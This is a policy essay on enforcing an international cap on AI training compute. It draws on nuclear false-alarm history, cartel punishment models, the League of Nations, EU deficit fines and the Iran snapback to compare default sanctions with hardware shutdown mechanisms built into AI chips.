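Adding a second sensor with the same error rates would greatly reduce false alarms if the two sensors' errors were independent. A trigger that fired only when both sensors reported a breach would catch about 90 of the 100 breaches and produce only about 4 false alarms, so about 96% of firings would be right. However, it would miss about ten breaches instead of five.

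The enforcers could instead let either sensor set off the trigger. That would catch nearly every breach but produce 392 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be real. This might be a sensible rule for sending inspectors, who can check whether the alarm was false, but not for starting sanctions.

But independence is hard to achieve. Suppose a shared fault, such as an error in the software that reads both sensors, has a 0.5% chance each month of making them both falsely report a breach. That adds about 50 false alarms in the 10,000 checks, and the share of correct firings drops from 96% to about 63%. A third sensor would help little if it fed into the same software.

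Successful deterrence also makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If fear of the penalty cut the monthly chance of a breach from 1% to 0.1%, only about one in 22 alarms from the original single sensor would be correct. Officials who knew this might start to ignore the sensor. Frequent false alarms would also weaken deterrence, as in the earlier game.

The risk of a false firing also grows with the number of sites. Checking 50 sites monthly means 600 checks a year. If each check had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false firing in a year would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. The members might accept that risk if a firing led to an extra inspection, but probably not if it shut down a country's largest data centre.

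It would also take years to show that a trigger was this accurate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, testers need about 3,000 checks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. At 600 checks a year, this would take five years, by which time the chips and training methods would have changed. Testing the detection rate is harder still, because it requires real or staged breaches.

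### The record of nuclear false alarms

Nuclear early-warning systems are the closest real precedent for such triggers. After two false alarms in June 1980, US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which warns the United States and Canada of missile attacks. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted how often NORAD staff had to confer about a possible warning.

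Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events or changes to the sensors, and another 147 to assess possible threats to North America. Four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none reached the final stage, which brings in the president. A trigger that fired at every possible threat would have fired almost twice a week for 18 months, though no attack occurred.

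Official sources disagree slightly about the number of threat assessment conferences. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts a fifth, on 6 June 1980. But the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts the alarm below that level.

The table includes two of those alarms and two later ones from the Soviet Union and Russia.

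| Date | Warning | Cause | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A full-scale Soviet attack | Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live system | Radars and satellites detected no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip altered NORAD's messages | The sensors showed nothing, and command posts received different numbers |
| 26 September 1983 | American missiles approaching the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds misled a Soviet satellite system | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it to be a malfunction |
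| 25 January 1995 | A possible missile launched near Norway | Russian radar crews had not received notice of a research rocket | Its path did not lead to Russia |

In 1979, a simulated attack appeared at four American command posts. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that radar sites reported no attack, and that officers were sceptical partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes.

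Reporters heard that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion because software for testing the computers had somehow passed simulated data to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The GAO report describes the remedy, a separate $16 million test centre.

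The false alarm in June 1980 began with messages that NORAD continually sent to other command posts to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, ordered crews to start their engines.

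The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different figures. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Engineers later added one and changed the format of the test messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors.

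During one of these false alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980. In the Archive's account, Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches.

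Both American errors came from equipment that the sensors shared. The United States used both infrared satellites and radar because the two were unlikely to give the same false reading. But the false data entered the computers that combined and distributed the results, so the second type of sensor helped only when somebody looked at its readings directly. A trigger for an AI cap would have the same weakness if chip logs and power readings reached it through one program.

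Petrov had less evidence. The system showed incoming missiles, but he reported a malfunction because he doubted that an American first strike would involve only a handful. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That may overstate the danger, since his superiors would still have had to order a launch, but they would have had only minutes to find the mistake.

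In 1995, Russian radar worked properly when it detected a Norwegian research rocket, but the radar crews had not received the notice Norway sent Russia beforehand. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, although people still disagree about how dangerous the incident was. A similar false alarm could happen under an AI cap if a state declared a permitted training run and the notice never reached the office that operated the trigger.

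Hart and Goldwater concluded that the warning system as a whole had worked in June 1980, because people had corrected the machines' errors. They recommended that the officers who decide whether an attack is under way remain separate from those who respond to it. An automatic penalty would combine these two jobs. Baker and colleagues have a similar worry about monitoring devices that can also impose penalties, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

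The record is not entirely comforting. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. According to the Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officers might have reacted more strongly if relations had been worse or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false warnings had continued despite the repairs.

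### Penalties that start at a threshold and then expire

If some alarms will always be false, the enforcers need a penalty that deters cheating but does not destroy the agreement after a mistake. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, where firms agree to limit production to keep prices high, but each can profit by secretly producing more. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not one another's output. The price may fall because a member has cheated or because customers are buying less.

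In the model, the firms keep to their limits while the price stays above an agreed threshold. If it falls below, they all produce freely for a set number of periods, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to the limits. If the expected loss outweighs the gain from cheating, nobody cheats. Weak demand still occasionally pushes the price below the threshold, and the firms punish one another even though they can work out that nobody has cheated. If they excused a low price whenever weak demand seemed to be the cause, a firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

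When deterrence works perfectly, every penalty follows a false alarm. That would be hard to accept in a treaty, because a government would have to endure sanctions that the other members did not believe it deserved. Sanctions with a fixed end are much easier to accept.

The earlier figures can be used to estimate how long sanctions should last. Suppose that a state gains 4 units from a breach and loses 1 unit for each month of sanctions, and that the trigger detects 95% of breaches and gives a false alarm in 2% of months. Five months of sanctions would be enough to deter a breach, because the expected additional loss from breaching, (0.95 − 0.02) × 5 = 4.65, is more than the gain of 4. A state that always complied would go an average of 50 months between the end of one set of sanctions and the next false alarm, and would spend about 9% of its time under sanctions. If sanctions were permanent,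 the chance that a false alarm would trigger them within three years would be slightly over 50%.

An AI agreement differs from the cartel in two ways, one helpful and one harmful. The cartel's firms cannot tell who cheated, so they all suffer, whereas an alarm at a data centre usually points to one country. But the firms all see the same price, while governments may rely on secret intelligence. If Washington imposed sanctions based on evidence that Beijing could not see, Beijing might treat the sanctions themselves as a breach. The trigger therefore needs readings that every member can examine.

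The economists Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) later changed the advice about where to set the threshold. In a passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that a milder penalty for a wider range of signals is generally less efficient, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less reliably. This favours a severe penalty that only extreme evidence can trigger.

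The advice makes sense when errors come from ordinary variation, as in a market, because an extreme reading is then unlikely unless somebody has cheated. It is less safe when errors come from broken equipment, which can also produce extreme readings. The false warning of 1979, for example, showed a full-scale attack.

People may also be slow to forgive. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* describes an experiment that tested Green and Porter's theory and a rival theory. Both had some support, but permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. If governments behave the same way, they will not reliably lift sanctions after a false alarm unless the agreement sets an end date for them in advance.

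### Whether AI analysis would reduce the errors

AI could probably improve some parts of detection. Developers can use the thousands of known data centres as examples to train software that recognises them in satellite images. AI could also compare chip logs with power records at many sites and pick out discrepancies that tired inspectors would miss. Horowitz makes a similar case for missile warning, where faster analysis could give leaders more time to think.

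No AI cap exists, so a detection system can't be trained on real breaches of one. The proposed American dead hand would likewise have no real attacks to train on. This matters because the data behind the 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack, and software trained on simulations might have been especially confident that the attack was real.

Human review is a weaker safeguard when reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to this bias and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Horowitz fears that a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to an AI system, or that a government might trust the system so completely that it no longer employed anyone in that position.

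Suppose a reviewer examines every alarm from the single sensor described earlier, which was right about one time in three. If she approves every real alarm and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 83% of the penalties that go ahead will be deserved. If automation bias leads her to reject only half of the false alarms, the figure falls to about 49%, even though a human is still formally in charge.

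The danger may change as people gain experience. Horowitz expects users to trust a new technology too much at first and overlook its errors. Later they may trust it too little, even after it has improved. Under an AI cap, officials who trusted the system too much would let false alarms through. If they trusted it too little, they would cancel penalties for real breaches, and a violator might count on that.

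Training can help, and Horowitz thinks armed forces have strong reasons to provide it. The enforcers could also have reviewers judge the raw readings before seeing the AI system's conclusion, much as Strategic Air Command began to compare NORAD's warnings with the sensor readings. Such a reviewer would be closer to a second independent sensor. The review might take several days, which would be acceptable for a run that needed months but too slow for a cluster that could break the cap in a day.

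## Sanctions that take effect by default

A trade embargo takes weeks or months to do harm, so enforcers can impose one as soon as an alarm is raised and still have time to check whether the alarm was false. In 1919, the founders of the League of Nations tried to make such sanctions compulsory. The European Union (EU) later adopted a similar arrangement for governments that borrow too much, as did the UN Security Council for Iran's nuclear programme.

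### The League of Nations and Italy

Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its promises had "ipso facto" committed an act of war against all the others. The other members undertook to cut off trade and financial dealings with it immediately. The article did not require a vote on these economic measures, and it gave nobody the power to suspend them.

But Article 16 did not specify who would decide whether a member had broken the Covenant. On 4 October 1921 the League's Assembly passed resolutions to guide members in applying the article. Each member would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred, and the League could phase in the sanctions or postpone them for some countries. Members still had a duty to punish a breach, but a government could now avoid that duty by deciding that no breach had occurred. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931,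 the members never declared that it had gone to war in violation of the Covenant, so they never applied Article 16.

They did better when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within four days the other members of the League's Council agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, and by 11 October fifty governments in the Assembly had agreed too. A committee then recommended that members stop lending Italy money, buying its goods, and selling it arms and certain materials, such as rubber and tin.

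These sanctions began on 18 November, 46 days after the invasion, and left out oil, coal and steel. Britain and France feared that an oil embargo would provoke Mussolini into attacking them. The United States, then the largest oil producer, was not a League member and could have kept selling oil. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League ended the sanctions in July.

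According to Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, Mussolini later said that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. He may have exaggerated, since American oil might have replaced some of what he lost, but his remark suggests that leaving oil out of the sanctions mattered. The members had agreed quickly and almost unanimously that Italy was the violator, yet each government still chose how much trade to give up.

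### Fines that stand unless ministers reject them

EU governments have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could recommend action against a country that borrowed too much, but finance ministers had to vote for it. In November 2003 they declined to act against France and Germany. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ministers' conclusions putting the two cases on hold, but accepted that ministers could fail to adopt the Commission's recommendations.

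Regulation 1173/2011, adopted in November 2011, reversed the voting rule for countries that use the euro. Once the ministers had found that a country had not taken effective action against its deficit, the Commission had 20 days to recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of GDP. The fine then took effect unless a qualified majority of ministers, excluding the accused country's, rejected it within ten days.

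Since 2014 a qualified majority has generally meant 55% of the countries voting, representing 65% of their combined population. To block a fine, a government needed allies with just over a third of the population under the old rule, but needs allies with nearly two-thirds under the reversed rule.

The first real test came in 2016. Spain's deficit had been 5.1% of GDP the year before, and Portugal's 4.4%. On 12 July the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action, which started the 20-day period. Spain faced a fine of about €2 billion, but the regulation let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if the country gave good reasons or the economic circumstances were exceptional. Both governments asked for leniency. On 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero, and in August the ministers agreed.

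The reversed vote had moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission, so the accused governments lobbied the Commission instead. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, where the seller could pay the third person to cancel it. The rule even made the Commission's leniency harder to overturn, because ministers who wanted a real fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation.

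A country's size may have mattered too. In May 2016 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its patience with France's deficit by saying "because it is France". But in 2015 EU ministers used an ordinary vote to fine Spain about €19 million because officials in Valencia had misreported their spending. The small amount and clear offence seem to have helped more than a reversed vote did. A 2024 reform introduced smaller deficit fines, of up to 0.05% of GDP every six months, partly because the Commission believed they would be easier to use.

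### How the Iran snapback turned the veto around

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its partners in the deal were the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU. The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously in Resolution 2231, which lifted the UN sanctions but provided a way to bring them back, known as the snapback. The UN (2015) published the full text in its account of the meeting. The procedure had three steps:

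1. A state that had taken part in the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member had submitted one after ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt such a resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

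The Council needed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, so a single veto from the United States, Britain or France was enough to bring the sanctions back. Russia or China could have protected Iran by vetoing a resolution to restore the sanctions, but no such resolution was needed.

The accuser had only to believe that Iran was in breach, and the resolution did not provide for a judge to decide whether it was. The Council said it would take into account the views of the states involved and of an advisory board. The accuser was the only state that could call off the process on its own, by telling the Council within the 30 days that the issue had been resolved.

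The United States was the first to try to use the snapback, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. It argued that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most Council members, including France and the United Kingdom, replied that a state could not use a deal it had abandoned. When Washington declared the sanctions restored that September, Secretary-General António Guterres took no action because he considered it uncertain whether the process had begun. Almost nobody else applied the sanctions. The snapback was supposed to be automatic, but it still depended on officials accepting that it had been triggered.

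### August and September 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, were still in the deal. By their account, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. They could have given notice at any time after that, but they waited until 2025, when they were running out of time because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. In the E3's *Annexe à la lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), each government invoked the snapback in its own right.

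On the same day, Russia and China put forward a draft to extend the deal and the resolution by six months, according to *Iran* (2025), an analysis by Security Council Report, which follows the Council. The E3 had offered to accept an extension if Iran resumed cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. The 30 days thus gave Iran a deadline, which a compellent threat needs. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA on 9 September, but the E3 did not think it went far enough.

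South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the required draft to continue sanctions relief, as Mishra (2025) reported for the UN's news service. The table shows the vote on that draft and two later votes.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | The sanctions were due to return |
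| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | The sanctions returned the next day |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russia and China vetoed it, so the mandate ended |

UN records show that the first draft received too few votes to pass, so nobody needed to veto it. Even so, the reversed rule decided the outcome. If the Council had voted on imposing sanctions instead, and every member had held the same view, the nine votes in favour would have been enough to pass a resolution, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

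The sanctions returned at midnight GMT, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York. This is probably why UN press officers date the return to 27 September and the E3 date it to the 28th.

### Whether the sanctions are in force

According to the UN account of the meeting, Russia's representative told the Council after the second vote, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia had already rejected the notice on 29 August in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025).

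In *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy (2025) argued on behalf of China, Iran and Russia that the E3 had no standing to invoke the snapback, because they had stopped keeping their side of the deal and had not exhausted its procedure for settling disputes. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October and the sanctions ended permanently.

The E3 replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and had followed every step of the resolution. They seem to have the stronger case on the text. Resolution 2231 "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure but does not require it before giving notice, and it does not require the accuser to have kept its own promises. Russia and China can appeal to the broader principle that a state should not profit from a deal it has broken, but they voted in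 2015 for a procedure without that safeguard.

UN staff treated the sanctions as restored. They notified all member states and put the lists of sanctioned people and companies back online. The EU reimposed its sanctions on 29 September 2025. More than a year later, the G7 countries promised to keep applying the UN measures, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

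But the restored sanctions also needed a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Security Council Report (2025) had relayed analysts' warnings that Russia and China might obstruct both, and they did. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that, by September 2026, the committee had not met in the year since its return. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee had no chair, and that the two countries had rejected all eight experts the UN Secretariat proposed for the panel.

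The panel therefore had no members when Russia and China vetoed the extension of its mandate on 17 September 2026. They again argued that the nuclear deal had removed all the UN measures (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Two weeks later the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

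Under Resolution 2231, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Appointing a chair, choosing experts and renewing the panel to oversee the sanctions still required agreement, so Russia and China could block those steps. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran, because no member can veto a procedural vote. UN press officers recorded 11 votes to 2 for holding such a meeting in March 2026, and Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) gives the same count for another on 27 October.

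At that October meeting, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for access to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The sanctions had evidently not brought Iran back into compliance, but they were hardly tested on their own, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and another war began in February 2026.

The threat of snapback had not kept Iran within its limits before 2025 either. This may be partly because the United States had restored its own sanctions in 2018, before Iran began to exceed those limits. By Myerson's rule, a threat deters only to the extent that compliance makes punishment less likely, and Iran was already suffering much of the punishment. China's representative made a similar point to the Council in September 2025, saying that American pressure had left Iran "no choice" but to reduce its compliance.

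### The finding, the legal effect and the carrying out

An agreement can automate finding a state in breach, giving that finding legal effect, or carrying out the penalty. Automating one of these steps does not automate the others.

| Case | Finding of a breach | Legal effect | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935 | Each member judged for itself | The duty to impose sanctions followed from the Covenant | Each government chose its own measures, on a committee's advice |
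| Spain and Portugal, 2016 | The Commission and the ministers judged | A fine would stand unless the ministers rejected it, but the Commission chose the amount | There was nothing to collect |
| Iran, 2025 | One state's accusation was enough | Sanctions returned unless the Council continued the relief | Governments, banks and customs officers had to act, and Russia and China refused |

Of these agreements, Resolution 2231 came closest to making the finding of a violation automatic, because it let an accusation substitute for a finding. None of them used a sensor to detect violations automatically.

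Whether default sanctions deter a breach can depend on how fully governments apply them. In the earlier game, a breach gained the violator 4 units and a full penalty cost it 10. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone finds a breach and a 30% chance that a council then votes for sanctions, and that governments apply only 60% of what the council orders. The violator's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.9 units, less than its gain, so it cheats. If sanctions took legal effect without a vote once a breach was found, the expected loss would rise to 3, still too little to deter it. If governments also applied 90% of the sanctions, the loss would be 4.5, and cheating would no longer pay. These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out false alarms.

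Governments may also be more willing to carry out a penalty that takes legal effect automatically. A minister who would not have proposed sanctions on a trading partner may accept them if the alternative is to break international law openly. The EU's quick action on Iran is consistent with this, although France and Germany had called for the sanctions.

### Which sanctions could follow a breach of an AI cap

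The members of an AI agreement could write three kinds of sanction in advance, covering chip exports, cloud computing and finance.

| Sanction | What could happen by default | Who would still have to act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Licences to sell chips and chipmaking machines to the violator lapse | Exporting governments, customs officers and manufacturers | Chips already delivered keep working |
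| Cloud access | Renting AI chips to the violator's companies becomes illegal | Cloud companies, which must identify their customers and close accounts | The violator can still use its own data centres |
| Finance | The assets of companies on an agreed list are frozen | Banks and the regulators who supervise them | Payments can move through countries outside the agreement |

Cloud access would be the quickest to cut off, because a provider can close an account within minutes. But the provider needs to know whose account to close, and a violator could rent through a company in another country. The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues includes identity checks on buyers of computing power, which would help providers identify violators. Financial sanctions could also start soon after a finding if the members had already agreed on a list of companies to sanction, since banks already check payments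 against such lists.

Export controls would have the most force against a country that depends on foreign chips, but China already faces American restrictions, so a threat to impose them would add little. Washington could give China something to lose by relaxing its restrictions when China joined the cap. As with the snapback, the restrictions would return if China broke the cap.

Punishing the United States in the same way would be harder. The governments best placed to cut off its chip supply include Taiwan, home of TSMC, and South Korea, a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory. Both rely on American military support. A treaty could automatically declare a halt to exports, but neither government seems likely to carry it out.

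Members could also write the penalty into their national laws, as the United States has done for nuclear tests. A 1994 law, the Glenn Amendment, requires sanctions against most countries that test a nuclear device. It did not prevent India and Pakistan from holding tests in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on both. By July Congress had exempted food exports, after American farmers faced losing wheat sales to Pakistan, and in October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year. Legislatures can repeal automatic sanctions, and voters harmed by the sanctions have a reason to want them repealed.

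Thirty days might also be too long for an AI cap. A large cluster could pass the draft treaty's limit within days, so sanctions that began after thirty could punish the violator but not stop the run. Under a cap of 10^27 operations, the same cluster would need years to reach the limit, and sanctions might begin early enough to make the violator give up.

### How far the AI proposals go

No published AI proposal appears to make sanctions as automatic as Resolution 2231 does. The export controls, production quotas and chip licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest would mostly apply before any breach, to keep computing power from potential violators. After a breach, regulators would have to decide whether to seize illicit chips or fine data centres. In the same plan, only the hardware shutdown would be automatic. The draft treaty leaves sanctions to its Council's discretion.

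By contrast, Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve a penalty. This would protect an innocent state, but it would also let a violator's allies block the penalty.

Governments might resist an AI snapback because the United States and China would each have to accept a procedure that the other could use against it. If the United States gave notice of a Chinese breach, China could give notice of an American one the same day, and a month later both would be under sanctions. This problem did not arise with Iran. The permanent members of the Security Council wrote that procedure for a country that had no veto, and Resolution 2231 includes a clause denying that the deal sets a precedent for any other state.

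The EU's version offers some protection against this. If sanctions followed an accusation only after inspectors had confirmed a breach, and a qualified majority of members other than the accuser and the accused could reject the sanctions, neither power could punish the other by accusation alone. The other members would need to be willing to vote against a superpower that made a false accusation. The treaty would also have to appoint the inspectors in advance and keep them in office until the members agreed on replacements. Otherwise, a state that expected an accusation could leave the posts empty.

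## Shutdown built into AI chips and data centres

Governments, banks and customs officers had to apply the restored sanctions on Iran, so Russia and China could weaken the sanctions by refusing to apply them. A chip that stops working when its owner exceeds an AI cap would not depend on these people to enforce the cap. Such a shutdown is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into an AI chip or its surroundings that reports, limits or stops the chip's use. No country enforces an AI cap this way, and most of the designs exist only on paper.

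### Five ways to stop a training run

| Design | What sets it off | Effect | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit on the chip | The chip's own count reaches the limit | The chip blocks the next step of the run | The run stops |
| Expiring licence | The licence runs out before a new one arrives | The chip stops or slows down | The chip stops |
| Remote off-switch | An official sends a command | The chip stops | The chip keeps running |
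| Limit on links between chips | Nothing, because the limit is always on | Chips exchange data too slowly to act as one large cluster | The limit stays in place |
| Power cut at a monitored site | Somebody turns off the supply | Everything on that supply stops | The site keeps running |

To enforce the compute limit, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that monitors all data entering or leaving the chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips pass partial results to one another. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to these results showing how many operations went into them, and the next processor adds its own count. If a run has used 9.99 × 10^23 operations and the next step would take it past 10^24, the processor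 blocks that step.

With this design, nobody has to accuse the violator, because the sensor, the trigger and the penalty are all in the same enclosure. A false alarm would stop one run but leave the chip free for other work. The count could still miss some breaches, since a developer could train several models separately, each below the limit, and combine them into a larger system. Petrie and colleagues expect, from intuition rather than measurement, that building a system this way would limit its capability.

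An expiring licence works more like a prepaid meter. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes the steps:

1. A security block, which is a small circuit on the chip, generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key and sends it back as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed allowance of operations to its counter.
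5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its own small part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or passing on data, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number changes each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. Petrie proposes putting thousands of blocks on each chip, so anyone trying to unlock a chip would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

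However, all these blocks could make the chip less reliable. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance per year of stopping by mistake, and one stopped block were enough to spoil the chip's results, about 1% of chips would fail each year without any breach.

Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so a manufacturer could help prevent it by allowing fast links only within a fixed group of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to limit traffic outside the group to less than one gigabyte per second. However, developers are learning to train models over slower links. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a DeepMind method that needs about a hundredth of the usual link capacity, and Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

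Cutting the power is the simplest method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the site must lose both its main and backup power, and that inspectors could confirm the shutdown from power readings and perhaps thermal images. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a power cut as a reliable last resort because a site's operator can cut power to all its chips from a single point.

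That may be true when a company has broken the rules and its government wants to stop it. If the government itself is the violator, the operator will probably obey the government, and a few foreign inspectors could not keep the police out of the switch room. The inspectors might also arrive too late. The draft treaty suggests they should be able to reach any large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. By the drafters' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in about three hours.

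### Why an expiring licence is harder to block

A remote shutdown command works only if it reaches the chip. A violator could keep its chips in a shielded room with no internet connection, or in a place the enforcers do not know about. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. The chip stops working when its licence expires, so an owner who blocks incoming messages also blocks the renewal needed to keep it running.

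An expiring licence is fail-deadly because losing contact triggers the penalty. Soviet planners rejected a timed version of Perimeter with this property because an order to stop might not get through. With chips, the same failure would interrupt computing for some days instead of starting a nuclear war, so enforcers could accept that risk much more readily.

They would still have to plan for accidents. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so every chip at a site would need a new licence after a blackout. If a storm also cut the site's internet connection, a compliant data centre would stay shut even after its electricity returned. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and delivering new ones by satellite or on a storage device if the network fails.

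A licence that lasts long enough to survive an outage may also give a cluster enough time to exceed the cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's cap in about 28 hours, so a licence for several days' work would be too long. If the cap were 10^27 operations, even 100,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach it, so weekly licences would leave time to repair a network and investigate an alarm.

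The default also depends on how the licensing office works. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that it could approve renewals automatically in normal conditions, which would spare officials much routine signing. But somebody would then have to tell the office to stop, and a violator could lobby that person, as Spain and Portugal lobbied the European Commission. To avoid this, the members could program the office to withhold renewals when an inspection report was missing or a reading was too high, but they would then be relying on the trigger to be accurate.

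### Taking away the gain

Sanctions penalise a breach, whereas a shutdown takes away the violator's gain. In the earlier game, the enforcer lost 2 units from a breach and would lose another 3 by punishing it, so it preferred to do nothing. If shutting down the violator's chips lost the enforcer 1 unit in trade but stopped the run in time, the enforcer would lose 1 by acting and 2 by doing nothing, so it would act even if nothing bound it to. Deciding on a shutdown is also easier than deciding on an embargo, because an official only has to leave a licence unsigned.

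Denial also has a weakness, because a violator with little to lose may keep trying. If an attempt takes 0.5 units to prepare and gains 4 if it succeeds, it is worth making unless the chance of being stopped is above 87.5%. If each attempt also brought an expected loss of 1.5 units from sanctions, a 50% chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it. Shutdown and sanctions therefore work better together than either does alone.

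A shutdown also reaches only the chips inside the regime, so it would miss hidden chips and older ones without the mechanism. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could decline to install new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without guarantee processors.

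Stopping the chips does not erase a finished model, and the violator could copy it to other machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose hardware that encrypts a model during training so that the model runs only on approved chips. This might keep it from spreading, but the developer could still misuse it on those chips.

### Three proposals compared

| Proposal | What would happen automatically | What people would decide | Who would hold the keys |
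|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chips stop at a compute limit or when their licensed allowance runs out | The limits, the approved hardware and any refusal to renew | A national regulator or a treaty body |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Little at first, because inspectors watch the chips | Which chips to power off, and whether to disable a violator's | No shared licence keys at the start, because control depends on access to the sites |
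| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and colleagues) | Chips block forbidden runs, and can stop or fall back to basic rules when a licence or ruleset expires | The rules, and licences for cases the chip cannot judge | Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states |

Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether each country would license its own chips. If the US licensed American data centres and China licensed Chinese ones, each government could stop its own companies but not the other government. Only a treaty body, or a foreign state with a share in the decision, could do that.

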